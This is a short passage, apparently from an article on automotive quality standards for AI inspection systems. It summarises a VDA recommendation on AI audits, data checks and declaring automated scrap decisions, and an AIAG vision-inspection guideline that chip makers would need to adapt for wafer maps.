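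VDA argues that AI now requires more, including audits of AI models, checks on data quality and origin, and a duty to declare automated decisions such as classifying parts as scrap. It also describes how to approve an AI system according to its risk. The volume is a non-binding recommendation, but a carmaker could write parts of it into a supply contract.

In the United States, AIAG's *AI Vision Inspection Application and Assessment Guideline* gives the automotive supply chain best practices for assessing AI inspection systems. It covers vision systems, but a wafer map is a grid of electrical test results, so a chip maker would have to adapt it.
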